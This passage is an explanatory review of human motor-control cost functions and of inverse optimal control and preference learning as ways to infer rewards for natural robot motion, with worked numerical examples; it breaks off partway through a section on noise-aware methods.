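# What human motor-control theory says about learning rewards for natural robot behavior

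## Human movement, cost functions and robot rewards

Motor control is the study of how the nervous system produces movement. Many researchers think people move in ways that keep some quantity low, such as effort or jerkiness, and that knowing this quantity would make the movement predictable. Engineers similarly train a robot by scoring what it does and adjusting its control program until the score is high. A score for natural movement is hard to write down, so some engineers estimate it from recordings of people moving or from people's opinions of how robots move.

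### Redundancy

When a person reaches for a cup on a table, the hand has to end at the cup, but the task leaves almost everything else open, including the hand's path, its speed, and how much of the motion comes from the shoulder, elbow or wrist. The elbow can hang low or swing outwards while the hand follows exactly the same line. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), who use the example of a cup of coffee in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, call it surprising that reaches are nevertheless so stereotyped, both when one person repeats a reach and when different people make it.

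A body can do the same task through many different movements, a property called redundancy. Researchers call the problem this poses the degrees-of-freedom problem and often trace it to the physiologist Nikolai Bernstein. A degree of freedom is one independent way of moving, such as bending the elbow. Mulla and Keir (2023), in *Neuromuscular control*, count 34 rotational degrees of freedom and more than 70 muscles in the human upper limb, but three numbers are enough to specify where in the room the hand should be.

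*A Vexing Question in Motor Control* (Morasso, 2022) separates this surplus into several levels. The skeleton has more joint motions than most tasks need. The same joints can reach the same goal along different paths and at different speeds. There are also many more muscles than joint motions, so a person can hold an arm in the same position but make it stiffer by tensing opposing muscles.

Spare degrees of freedom are useful because they let a person reach around an obstacle or carry on when some muscles tire, as *Human arm redundancy* points out. Robots have them too. *Optimization as Motion Selection Principle in Robot Action* describes a humanoid with 30 joints picking up a ball. The position of the hand has three dimensions and the posture of the robot has 30, so the engineer needs another criterion for choosing among the postures that put the hand at the ball.

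### Cost functions and the forward problem

A cost function is a criterion that gives each possible movement a number and selects the movement with the lowest one. For an arm, the number might measure jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), torque (the turning force at a joint) or energy. Researchers choose a list of such quantities as candidate costs. For example, Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow seven for a reach, including hand speed, joint acceleration and joint torque. They compute the joint-acceleration cost by squaring the acceleration of each joint at each instant and adding up the results over the whole movement.

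People may well care about several of these quantities at once. A composite cost is therefore a weighted sum of candidate costs:

C(x) = w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + wₘcₘ(x)

Here x is a movement, c₁ to cₘ are the candidate costs, and each weight w sets how much its candidate counts. Bečanović, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the Quality of a Set of Basis Functions*, add the usual conditions that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to one. Doubling every weight doubles the cost of every movement, so the same movement still has the lowest cost. Only the proportions between the weights matter, so fixing their sum loses no generality.

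A toy example with invented numbers shows how the weights determine the outcome. Suppose that there are only three ways to reach the cup and that jerk and energy are already on comparable scales.

| Reach | Jerk | Energy | Cost at equal weights | Cost at jerk 0.8, energy 0.2 | Cost at jerk 0.2, energy 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 4 | 10 | 7.0 | **5.2** | 8.8 |
| Middling | 6 | 7 | **6.5** | 6.2 | 6.8 |
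| Thrifty | 9 | 6 | 7.5 | 8.4 | **6.6** |

If jerk and energy are weighted equally, the intermediate reach is best. Someone who cared mostly about jerk would make the smooth reach, and someone who cared mostly about energy would make the low-energy one.

Working out the movement from the cost is called the forward problem, or direct optimal control. A real arm can reach a target in infinitely many ways, so a computer has to search among them. *Adaptive use of interaction torque during arm reaching movement* formally defines the task as finding the commands, and the resulting trajectory, that obey the arm's mechanics, move the arm from a resting posture to the target in a given time, and minimize the cost. The researcher therefore needs a model of the body as well as a cost.

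Mehrdad and colleagues treat the cost as a compact description of regularities in how people move. They acknowledge that people are not strictly optimal, and the theory does not require them to be. It also does not require the brain to calculate the cost.

### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, researchers record people moving, assume that the movements are optimal or nearly so, and look for the cost function that would make them so. Movement scientists call this inverse optimal control. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011), in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, contrast it with the older method of guessing one plausible cost and checking its predictions against the data. Inverse reinforcement learning is the machine-learning form of the same inference. It usually includes a probability model of imperfect behaviour, in which costly movements are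 unlikely but possible.

The toy example also shows why the inverse problem is harder than the forward problem: it has a range of solutions instead of one. Suppose a researcher sees a person make the middling reach and wants to know the weights. Using the costs in the table, any weight on jerk between 0.25 and 0.6, with the remainder on energy, gives that reach the lowest total cost.

### How a robot learns from a reward

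A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, so higher is better. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function to train a machine. The robot, usually simulated at first, has a policy, which is a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Today the policy is most often a neural network. The robot acts, the reward function assigns a number to each step, and the training algorithm changes the policy to make actions that led to a high total more likely. This repeats, often for the equivalent of hundreds or thousands of hours. Almani and colleagues note that maximizing total reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to minimizing total cost in optimal control.

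For many goals, an engineer can write the reward by hand, for instance by giving points for each metre walked and a large penalty for falling. Such a reward does not favour a walk that looks human, so training may well produce a fast gait that no person would use. The engineer can add penalties for jerk and energy and tune their weights until the result looks right, which amounts to writing a composite cost by trial and error.

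Preference learning replaces the tuning with human choices. People watch pairs of behaviours and pick the better one, and a program fits a reward function to their choices. *HumanTracker* (2026) argues for pairs because people can often recognise quality more readily than researchers can write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), each clip lasts one to two seconds, and the person marks one clip as better, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. Meanwhile, the policy trains on the latest fitted reward, and its newest attempts supply the next clips.

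To get from choices to numbers, the program needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If R(A) is the total reward over clip A and R(B) the total over clip B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in rewards, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If one clip has reward 2 and another has reward 1, the function gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, so people should prefer the first clip about 73 per cent of the time. The chance is 50 per cent when the rewards are equal and about 95 per cent when the first clip's reward is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

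Fitting means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula contains only the difference between two rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 would explain the choices exactly as well as 2 and 1. The scale's zero point is therefore arbitrary, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a learned reward as a proxy built from comparisons, not as an absolute measure.

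In practice, a learned reward is seldom used alone. The method in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, adds the learned reward to an ordinary task reward, so that training rewards the robot for doing its task as well as for qualities such as smoothness and safety.

Preference learning is also an inverse problem, since it infers a hidden reward from human behaviour. But people comparing clips sit still and judge movements made by another body, whereas people in a motion-capture laboratory move their own bodies and bear the effort.

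### Naturalness, predictability and legibility

Which property of robot motion the viewers judge depends on what the researcher asks them. Three such properties are easy to confuse, and one example can show how they differ. A robot arm is about to pick up a blue cup that stands just to the right of a red one.

Naturalness is how closely people judge a motion to resemble a living person's. Predictability is how well the motion matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. Legibility is how early and confidently an observer who does not know the goal can infer it from the motion.

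If the arm reaches straight for the blue cup, the motion is predictable, because an observer who knows the goal would expect it. An observer who does not know the goal has to wait, because for most of the way the hand could be heading for either cup. If the arm instead swings out to the right at the start and comes in from the side, this observer can identify the blue cup almost at once, so the motion is more legible. It is also less predictable, because an observer who knows the goal would not expect the detour.

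Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion, challenging a common assumption in robotics that expected motion is automatically clear. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain that predictability involves inferring the motion from the goal, while legibility involves inferring the goal from the motion. They compare predictable motion to writing in a diary, which people do by habit and with little effort, and legible motion to writing a page that someone else must read, which takes more effort. The two properties do not always conflict, since a direct reach would be both predictable and legible if there were only one cup on the table.

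Naturalness can differ from both predictability and legibility. Suppose a robot arm moves straight to the blue cup at constant speed and stops abruptly. A technician who has worked beside it for a month would expect that movement but would never mistake it for a person's. A person may also reach naturally for one of two cups and leave an onlooker unsure which one until the last moment. Asking people which clip looks more human, which movement they expected, or which cup the arm is reaching for can therefore produce different rewards and different robot behavior.

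### Identifiability and transfer

A cost function is identifiable if the available data could distinguish it from every alternative. In the toy example, the weights were not identifiable from the single reach because a range of weights fitted it. Real data can be ambiguous in the same way. Berret and colleagues observe that models minimising quite different quantities make acceptable predictions for the same simple reaches.

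This uncertainty doesn't matter while the task stays the same, because all the remaining candidates predict the same movement. It begins to matter in transfer, which means using a cost or reward inferred in one task to predict or produce movement in another. Suppose two researchers have both seen the middling reach. One infers a jerk weight of 0.3 and the other 0.5, and both weights fit the observation perfectly. Then someone fills the cup to the brim. It can now be lifted gently, with jerk 5 and energy 12, or briskly, with jerk 8 and energy 10. The first researcher calculates a cost of 9.9 for the gentle lift and 9.4 for the brisk one, and so predicts the brisk lift. The second calculates 8.5 and 9.0, and so predicts the gentle lift. At least one of them is wrong, and the original data could not have shown which.

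Robot learning has the same difficulty. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) address it by collecting demonstrations under different physical conditions, such as by changing the objects' mass or friction, since a single setting reveals only part of the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for some kinds of training data, two rewards that no observation could tell apart may differ without limit wherever the physics has changed.

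Even if better data let a researcher determine the exact weights for one task, those weights could still predict movement in the next task badly, because people may weigh jerk and energy differently when they are tired or when the cup is full.

Robot builders who learn a reward from human evidence face an inference that movement scientists have attempted for decades, with cost functions in place of rewards. How much they can learn from that experience depends partly on whether recordings of human movement have ever singled out one cost, and whether such a cost has held up in a new task. It also depends on whether people judge a robot's motion by the same criteria that shape their own. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, warn that computational work on predictability often assumes that observer and robot share one cost, although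 an observer can have expectations about the robot without reproducing its calculation. If people use different criteria to judge motion, even a perfect account of how they reach for a cup would not show which robot they would prefer to watch doing it.

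## The view that movement minimises a cost

Movement scientists first looked for the cost by guessing one and testing it against recorded movements. The method is appealing because a short formula can predict the hand's position and speed at every instant of a reach from only the start, target and duration, even if nobody has recorded that reach. It is also reasonable to expect people to move almost optimally, because they repeat everyday movements thousands of times and practice tends to remove errors and wasted effort.

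The early guesses about what movement minimises tried to explain a regularity in recordings that Pietro Morasso published in 1981, of people moving one hand between targets in a horizontal plane. *Formation and Control of Optimal Trajectory in Human Multijoint Arm Movement* (Uno, Kawato and Suzuki, 1989) recounts that the hand usually followed a roughly straight path, and its speed rose and fell in a single bell-shaped curve. The angles and speeds of the shoulder and elbow, however, differed widely from one part of the workspace to another. People therefore seemed to be planning the motion of the hand and letting the joints follow.

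### Minimum jerk

In 1985 Tamar Flash and Neville Hogan proposed that people make the motion of the hand as smooth as possible, by which they meant that its jerk stays low. For a hand with coordinates x and y that moves for a time T, the cost is

C = ½ ∫₀ᵀ [(d³x/dt³)² + (d³y/dt³)²] dt

The third derivative of position is jerk, and squaring it makes one violent jolt cost more than several mild ones.

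The calculus of variations can be used to find the movement that minimises this cost. If a movement is the best one, no small change that leaves its beginning and end untouched can lower the cost. This condition requires the sixth derivative of position to be zero throughout the movement. Only polynomials of degree five or lower satisfy that, so only six coefficients remain to be found.

The ends of the movement supply the six coefficients. Let s = t/T be the fraction of the time that has passed and p(s) the fraction of the distance that the hand has covered. The hand starts at position zero with no speed and no acceleration, which removes the constant term and the terms in s and s². What remains is p(s) = as³ + bs⁴ + cs⁵. At s = 1 the hand has arrived, and its speed and acceleration are zero again:

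- a + b + c = 1
- 3a + 4b + 5c = 0
- 6a + 12b + 20c = 0

The only solution is a = 10, b = −15 and c = 6, so

p(s) = 10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵

In *Supplementary documents for “Computational Neurobiology of Reaching and Pointing”*, Shadmehr and Wise say that a hand moving from any position x₀ to any position x₁ should be at x₀ + (x₁ − x₀)p(s). Differentiating p(s) gives the speed, which is 30s²(1 − s)² times the mean speed. The speed curve is symmetrical and peaks halfway through the movement, at 30/16 = 1.875 times the mean.

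Take a reach of 30 cm that lasts 0.7 s. The mean speed is 0.30/0.7, or 0.43 m/s, and the peak is 0.80 m/s.

| Time (s) | Distance covered (cm) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.175 | 3.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.35 | 15.0 | 0.80 |
| 0.525 | 26.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 30.0 | 0 |

The hand covers a tenth of the distance in the first quarter of the time and about four fifths of it in the middle half. Because x and y both follow p(s), they stay in proportion and the path is a straight line. The model therefore reproduces both of Morasso's regularities given only the start, the end and the duration. Flash and Hogan also applied it to movements through a via-point, a point the hand must pass through on its way. For these movements, the model produces a curved path on which the hand slows where the bend is sharpest. Earlier recordings of curved movements had shown the same slowing.

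### Minimum torque change

The formula for minimum jerk contains nothing about the arm. A long arm, a short arm and an arm holding a brick should all trace the same path at the same speeds. Uno and colleagues found this very strange and proposed a cost that depends on the forces that the arm has to produce:

C = ½ ∫₀ᵀ Σᵢ (dτᵢ/dt)² dt

Here τᵢ is the torque at joint i, and the sum runs over the joints. The cost is low when torques rise and fall gradually. Minimising it does not give a simple polynomial, because the torque at the shoulder depends on the elbow's motion. Uno and colleagues therefore modelled the arm as two rigid links in a horizontal plane and used a computer to improve a trial movement step by step. In the example they show, ten iterations were enough.

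For reaches between targets in front of the body, the model again predicted a nearly straight path with a bell-shaped speed curve. The two models make different predictions for other movements, which Uno and colleagues tested in people. The participants held the handle of a jointed measuring arm and could not see their hand.

In one test, the reach began with the arm stretched out to the side. Minimum jerk predicts a straight path for this reach, and minimum torque change predicts a gently curved one. Almost all of the 16 participants' paths curved gently, and the few straighter ones also bulged slightly in the predicted direction. In another test, a spring pulled on the hand with a force of between 3.3 and 10.4 newtons, according to the model. People's paths varied at first, but with practice they settled on nearly the same curved path each time, which was close to the torque-change prediction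 rather than the straight line that minimum jerk predicts.

A test with via-points gives stronger evidence for the torque-change model. People moved one hand between the same two targets, passing through one of two points on opposite sides of the straight line between them. The points were equally far from the line, but one was farther from the body and the other nearer. The jerk cost does not depend on the position of the shoulder, so the minimum-jerk model predicts that the two movements will be mirror images. The torque-change model predicts one speed peak on the outer route and two on the inner route, which matches how people moved.

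These results are strong evidence against minimum jerk as a general law of arm movement, although they rest on plotted curves, often from only four trials per movement, with no measure of how closely the model matches the recordings. Uno and colleagues also discuss how minimum jerk might still hold: the nervous system might plan a straight path but execute it imperfectly, so that the arm's mechanics and the spring bend it. They accept that this could explain the spring result but doubt that it could explain the difference between movements through the two via-points.

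### Minimum variance

Neither model convincingly explains why people would minimise jerk or torque change. Uno and colleagues suggest that minimising torque change may reduce wear on the body and keep energy use fairly low, or that it may be a side effect of how networks of neurons settle into a solution. Harris and Wolpert (1998), in *Signal-dependent noise determines motor planning*, object that nobody has explained why evolution would have favoured minimising these quantities, or how the brain could estimate them and add them up over a movement. They propose that people instead minimise the scatter in where the hand or eye ends up, because reducing it has an obvious use.

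Their theory's one physiological assumption is that the noise in motor neurons, the cells that drive the muscles, grows with the signal. Earlier recordings had put the standard deviation of these neurons' firing at 10 to 25 per cent of the mean. If u is the size of a command, its noise has variance ku², where k is a constant. Suppose a movement needs a total push of 10 units. A single push of 10 has a noise variance of 100k. Two separate pushes of 5, if they have the same effect on the final position, have a combined variance of 25k + 25k = 50k. Splitting the push halves the variance, so a person who only wants to be accurate will avoid sudden, forceful commands and move smoothly as a result.

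In the full model, each command also counts according to how strongly it affects the final position. Harris and Wolpert fix the duration and look for the sequence of commands that minimises the variance of position, summed over a short period after the movement should have ended. They applied this to several kinds of movement and compared the results mostly with data that other researchers had published:

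- In saccades, the rapid jumps of the eye from one point to another, the predicted speed curve is symmetrical for small jumps and has a long slowing phase for large ones. The peak speed also stops rising at jumps of about 30 degrees, as it does in people.
- In arm movements, the predicted speed is bell-shaped, and it stays almost the same when the model arm's inertia is doubled or halved. People likewise return to a bell-shaped curve once they have adapted to a load.
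- When people draw curves, they slow down in the bends, and their speed is roughly proportional to the cube root of the radius of curvature. A bend with one eighth of the radius therefore halves the speed. The model's best way of tracing an ellipse gave an exponent of 0.32, close to one third.

The best evidence for the theory is that the same assumption accounts for movements of both the eye and the arm, which have very different mechanics. The theory also makes learning easier to understand, because a person can see or feel a missed target and improve over repeated attempts without computing an integral of squared jerk.

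### Optimal feedback control

The models so far describe an average movement and leave out how people correct a movement while making it. *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002), by Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan, starts from the puzzle that people reliably achieve their goals with movements they rarely repeat in detail. If the nervous system had a single best path and steered the hand back to it after every disturbance, one would expect the details to repeat as well.

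Todorov and Jordan look for the best rule for reacting, instead of the best path. Todorov and Jordan describe the body by a list of numbers x, such as joint angles and speeds, which changes under commands u that carry signal-dependent noise. The senses report on x imperfectly. At each moment t the cost is

xₜᵀQₜxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ

The first term is a weighted sum of squares that penalises errors, and the matrix Qₜ determines which errors count and when. For a reach, this term might include only the hand's distance from the cup at the end of the movement. The second term penalises effort, measured by the size of the commands. The solution is a formula that, like a robot's policy, turns the current estimate of the body's state into the next command.

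The best rule corrects a deviation from the average movement only when it interferes with the task. Todorov and Jordan call this minimal intervention in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*. Suppose two fingers have to press with a total force of 10 newtons and each aims for 5. If one drifts up to 5.5 while the other drifts down to 4.5, the total is still right and neither finger needs to adjust. If both drift up to 5.5, the total is 11 and both should ease off. Correcting a harmless deviation would gain nothing, and the extra command would take effort and add noise.

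This gives a prediction that a model of the average movement cannot make. Errors should be larger in the directions that don't matter, so in the finger task one force should tend to fall when the other rises. O'Sullivan, Burdet and Diedrichsen (2009), in *Dissociating Variability and Effort as Determinants of Coordination*, found this pattern, with an average correlation of −0.28 between the two forces within a trial. When they gave each finger its own target, so that every deviation mattered, the correlation was close to zero, at 0.02. Only four people did this second task, but the change is what the theory predicts, and it suggests that the negative correlation came from the task and not from shared noise.

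### Effort against accuracy

Optimal feedback control puts accuracy and effort into the same cost, which raises the question of how much weight each has. Ordinary reaches are poor evidence on this because minimising variance under signal-dependent noise means keeping the sum of squared commands low, and that sum is also the usual measure of effort. O'Sullivan and colleagues mainly aimed to find a task in which minimising variance and minimising effort would predict different movements.

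The researchers used differences in strength and steadiness between fingers. Fifteen participants pressed on two force sensors, with the index or little finger of each hand, and held a total of 4, 8, 12 or 16 newtons for seven seconds. A cursor showed the total force, and participants earned more points the closer they kept it to the goal. The researchers also tested each finger alone to measure its maximum force and how much its force fluctuated.

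Someone who cared only about accuracy would give each finger a share of the load inversely proportional to the square of its relative fluctuation. On average, the force of the right index finger fluctuated by 0.82 per cent and that of the left little finger by 1.61 per cent, so the index finger should carry about 79 per cent of the load, or 7.9 newtons out of 10. Someone who cared only about minimising the sum of squared forces would split the load evenly, because 5² + 5² is smaller than the sum of squares for any other split of 10. If each force is divided by the finger's maximum before squaring, minimising the sum gives the stronger finger more of the load.

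Variability alone did not predict how people shared the force. They favoured the index finger, but shared the force much more evenly than accuracy required. O'Sullivan and colleagues then fitted a weighted sum of all three terms. Variability received about 13 per cent of the weight, and plain squared force received most of the rest. A model without the variability term fitted worse, so accuracy played a part. These percentages depend on how the researchers scaled the three quantities, which have different units.

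Surprisingly, effort dominated even though the points depended only on accuracy. But the participants lost little accuracy by favouring low effort. The researchers calculated that the chosen split raised the fluctuation of the total by only about 7 per cent over the best achievable. The result may not carry over to a task where success depends on an uneven split.

The weights also change with the force. Kolossiatis, Charalambous and Burdet (2016), in *How Variability and Effort Determine Coordination at Large Forces*, repeated the experiment with 14 people and forces of up to 28 newtons. At low forces they confirmed the earlier result. From about 20 newtons, force relative to the finger's maximum had as much weight as plain force, and noise had almost none. Some of this shift may have been unavoidable, because the analysis used the left little and right index fingers, and the left little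 finger could hold only 12.7 newtons on average, too little for an even split of 26 newtons.

### The cost of time

Effort and endpoint scatter both usually fall when a person moves more slowly, and so does jerk. For the minimum-jerk path over a distance D, the cost works out as

C = 360D²/T⁵

Doubling the duration of a movement makes the jerk cost 32 times smaller. The cost keeps falling as the duration increases, so a person who minimised jerk alone would never finish the movement. The same is true of torque change for a reach in a horizontal plane. Researchers avoid this problem by setting the duration themselves, so these models explain the shape of a movement but not its speed.

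The simplest remedy is to add a penalty for time. If each second adds w to the cost, the total is 360D²/T⁵ + wT. The first term falls as T grows and the second rises, and their sum is lowest when T⁶ = 1800D²/w. Duration then grows with the cube root of distance. If a 30 cm reach takes 0.7 s, a 60 cm reach should take 0.88 s, and its mean speed should rise from 0.43 to 0.68 m/s. People do move faster over longer distances. A linear penalty is the easiest case to work out, and a different penalty would give a different relation between duration and distance.

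Harris and Wolpert bring in time by another route. They assume that people move as fast as they can while still being accurate enough for the task. In their simulation a fingertip had to land on a target 95 per cent of the time, and they looked for the shortest duration that allowed it. The result follows Fitts's law, a long-established regularity in pointing:

T = a + b log₂(2A/W)

A is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants. Doubling the distance adds the same amount of time as halving the width. Time is a cost in this account as well, because if finishing early didn't matter, the best policy would be to move very slowly for the sake of accuracy.

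Speed therefore reflects a balance between effort and time, and a person may move slowly because they place a high cost on effort or a low cost on time. O'Sullivan and colleagues cite a study of people with Parkinson's disease who were as accurate as healthy people at the same speed and could move just as fast when told to, yet were reluctant to do so. They interpret this reluctance as an abnormally high cost of effort, although a low cost of time would also slow a person down.

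### Different costs, similar reaches

Once the duration is fixed, the models are hard to tell apart on the most studied movement, reaching between points in a horizontal plane. Uno and colleagues acknowledge that their predictions for reaches in front of the body coincide with those of minimum jerk. Berret and colleagues say that both models and minimum variance predict nearly straight paths with bell-shaped speed profiles for horizontal reaches, and that all three are acceptable given how much people vary and how much any model of the arm simplifies.

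The different models favour similar movements. In a single joint with no friction, torque is inertia multiplied by angular acceleration, so the rate of change of torque is inertia multiplied by angular jerk, and the same movement minimises both. Minimum variance also favours smoothness, because it penalises large commands and abrupt movements need them. Harris and Wolpert rightly count it as a success that their bell-shaped curve changes little when the arm's inertia is doubled, but a shape that varies so little under different assumptions is weak evidence for any one of them.

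The experiments with via-points and the spring could distinguish between two of the costs because they changed the ordinary reach. Berret and colleagues try to do the same by loosening the goal of the task. In their simulations, the minimum-jerk and minimum-torque-change paths differ more when the hand may touch anywhere along a long bar than when it must reach a single point.

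## The view that the cost can be recovered from recordings

A researcher who tests one guessed cost at a time cannot test every mixture that people might use. In inverse optimal control, a computer searches for the weights that best explain the recordings.

This approach covers infinitely many composite costs and can give each person different weights, whereas most earlier studies looked for one cost that suited everybody. It also produces a formula that an engineer can use to generate new movements for a robot. The main practical obstacle is noise, because motion capture is inexact and people never repeat a movement perfectly. The five main procedures for finding the weights differ in how they treat this noise.

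### Searching on two levels

The most direct procedure puts one search inside another. Oguz, Zhou and Wollherr (2018), in *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions*, write it as two linked problems, which in the notation used so far are:

- Outer problem: find the weights w that minimise the distance between x\*(w) and the recorded movement.
- Inner problem: x\*(w) is the movement that minimises w₁c₁(x) + … + wₘcₘ(x) while obeying the arm's mechanics and reaching the target.

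The computer guesses some weights, solves the forward problem for them, measures how far the resulting movement is from the recorded one, and adjusts the guess. It repeats this until no adjustment brings the two movements closer.

An example with invented numbers shows the steps. Someone touches a vertical pole. Let x be the height of the touch above a mark and y the distance by which the hand strays sideways, both in centimetres. There are two candidate costs:

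- c₁ = x² + 100y²
- c₂ = (x − 10)² + y²

The cost c₁ is lowest for a touch at the mark, and c₂ is lowest for a touch 10 cm above it. Both penalise straying, but c₁ does so a hundred times as heavily. If the weights are w for c₁ and 1 − w for c₂, the best movement touches the pole x = 10(1 − w) cm above the mark and does not stray (y = 0). Suppose the person touches the pole 4 cm above the mark without straying. A first guess of w = 0.5 predicts 5 cm, which is too high. A guess of 0.7 predicts 3 cm, which is too low, and 0.6 predicts the recorded 4 cm.

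With a realistic arm, the inner problem has no such formula. Berret and colleagues report that solving it once could take a few minutes, and they had to solve it roughly 10,000 times to find weights for 20 people. The inner solutions are also approximate, so the distance changes unevenly with the weights, and its slope is unreliable for guiding the outer search. The search may settle on weights that are better than any nearby but not the best overall, so researchers restart it from several guesses. Oguz, Zhou and Wollherr found the procedure too slow for a robot that must predict a human partner's reach as it happens.

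The advantage of the two-level search is that it works fairly well despite noise. If the hand in the example strays by 1 mm, the prediction closest to the recording is still the one with x = 4 and y = 0, so the inferred weight is still 0.6.

### Minimising the violation of optimality

A faster procedure never solves the forward problem. It uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, or KKT conditions, which any lowest-cost movement must satisfy (given some technical assumptions). Where nothing constrains the movement, they require the slope of the cost to be zero in every direction, since otherwise a small change would lower the cost. Real movements have constraints, such as ending at the cup. If each constraint has the form hⱼ(x) = 0, the condition is

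∇C(x) + Σⱼ νⱼ∇hⱼ(x) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the slope in all directions, and the numbers νⱼ, called multipliers, allow the cost to slope in directions that the constraints block.

A recording of a perfectly optimal movement would satisfy this equation for the right weights. The researcher can therefore substitute the recording for x and find the weights and multipliers that bring the left-hand side closest to zero. Both enter the equation linearly, so this is an ordinary least-squares problem, which a computer can solve almost instantly even for a detailed model of the body.

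In the pole example, the slope with respect to height at x = 4 is 20w − 12, which is zero at w = 0.6. The method gives this correct weight only if y is exactly zero. If the hand strays sideways by 1 mm, so that y = 0.1, the sideways slope is 19.8w + 0.2. No permitted weight makes this zero, but a smaller w reduces it. The sum of the two squared slopes is lowest at w = 0.30, which puts the best touch at 7 cm instead of 4, so a 1 mm sideways error changes the predicted height by 3 cm.

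The method fails here because it measures error by steepness rather than distance. Quantities such as jerk are steep in the same way as c₁, because differentiating position three times greatly magnifies small, rapid errors. More recordings do not necessarily help. A second reach that strays 1 mm to the other side gives exactly the same weight, because squaring the slope removes its sign.

Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, cite proofs that the method is statistically inconsistent, meaning that its estimates need not approach the true weights as noisy data accumulate. They also cite simulations in which noise of only 0.1 degrees in the joint angles led to large errors in both the weights and the movement. Real recordings are much less accurate. In their 2022 paper, Bečanović and colleagues put the error in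 hip angles during walking at several degrees.

Solving the forward problem with the inferred weights and comparing the solution with the recorded movement is a simple check that would expose many bad results. Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet say that studies using the KKT method have rarely done this, and conclude that nobody should use the method in its current form.

### Combining the two searches

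Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet keep the aim of the two-level search but use the KKT conditions to speed it up. They solve for the weights, the movement and the multipliers at the same time, minimising the distance between the computed movement and the recording. The computed movement must satisfy the KKT conditions, but the recording need not. In the pole example, the method would search only movements with y = 0, treat the 1 mm as error, and return w = 0.6.

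They tested this on a simulated arm with two links, each 1 m long and weighing 1 kg, that made a reach lasting 1.2 seconds. The arm minimised a weighted mix of five costs: joint velocity, joint torque, hand velocity, joint jerk and torque change. They then added random noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to each joint angle and tried to recover the cost weights. The combined search took 0.549 seconds on average, 15 times faster than an ordinary two-level search, which took 8.24 seconds.

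The error in the recovered movement grew in proportion to the noise, without the sudden failures of the KKT method. The weights were less reliable, and at some noise levels they were wrong even when the method recovered the movement well. Bečanović and colleagues attribute this to overlap between candidate costs such as joint velocity and joint jerk. Different costs can fit the same movement equally well even without noise, so a better search cannot remove this problem entirely.

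The test was also easy, because the simulated arm did minimise a mix of the five candidates, whereas nobody knows whether a person does. The method leaves out limits on joint angles or muscle strength, which would complicate the mathematics. A movement can also satisfy the KKT conditions without having the lowest cost, just as the top of a hill is as level as the bottom of a valley. This did not happen in the simulations, but it could with a more complicated body.

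Any of these procedures will return weights even if no mix of the candidates describes the movement. To detect this, Bečanović and colleagues proposed in 2022 measuring the distance between the recording and the closest movement that is optimal for some set of weights. If that distance is large, the list of candidates is wrong and the weights mean little. The exact distance is usually too hard to compute, but for some simple kinds of cost they calculate a lower bound on it. A high lower bound is enough to reject the list.

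### Treating costly movements as unlikely

The procedures so far look for the one best movement and count everything else as error. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, instead gives every possible movement a probability:

P(x) = e^−C(x) / Z

Z is the sum of e^−C(x) over all possible movements, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Among all distributions with the same average value of each candidate cost, this one has the highest entropy, meaning its probabilities are the most spread out, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those averages.

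In the earlier example of three reaches for a cup, equal weights on jerk and energy gave costs of 7.0 for the smooth reach, 6.5 for the middling one and 7.5 for the thrifty one. Under this model, a person would choose the middling reach about half the time, the smooth one 31 per cent of the time and the thrifty one 19 per cent. If both weights double, the middling reach's share rises to about 67 per cent. The overall size of the weights therefore matters in this model, because it describes how consistently the person chooses low-cost movements.

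Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded movements most probable. At those weights, the average jerk and energy the model predicts equal the averages in the recordings. If people move more smoothly than the model predicts, the weight on jerk has to rise. Z is hard to compute because it is a sum over all possible movements, and a real arm has infinitely many, so the computer has to approximate it.

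The model treats all imperfection in movement as occasional choices of higher-cost movements. Camera noise raises the average jerk of the recordings, so it tends to make people seem to care less about jerk than they do. Real variability is also a problem, because it comes partly from the muscles and senses and need not follow the cost.

### Modelling the mover's own noise

Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, start from optimal feedback control with signal-dependent noise. In this model the mover acts on an estimate of where the hand is, which the researcher cannot see. Their method infers the cost in four steps:

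1. For a trial set of cost parameters, compute the best rule for reacting and the best way of estimating the body's state from noisy senses.
2. Go through the recording moment by moment, keeping track of what the mover probably believed about the state of the body.
3. Use this to predict the next point in the recording, and calculate how probable the actual next point was.
4. Multiply these probabilities over all moments and recordings, then change the parameters to make the product larger.

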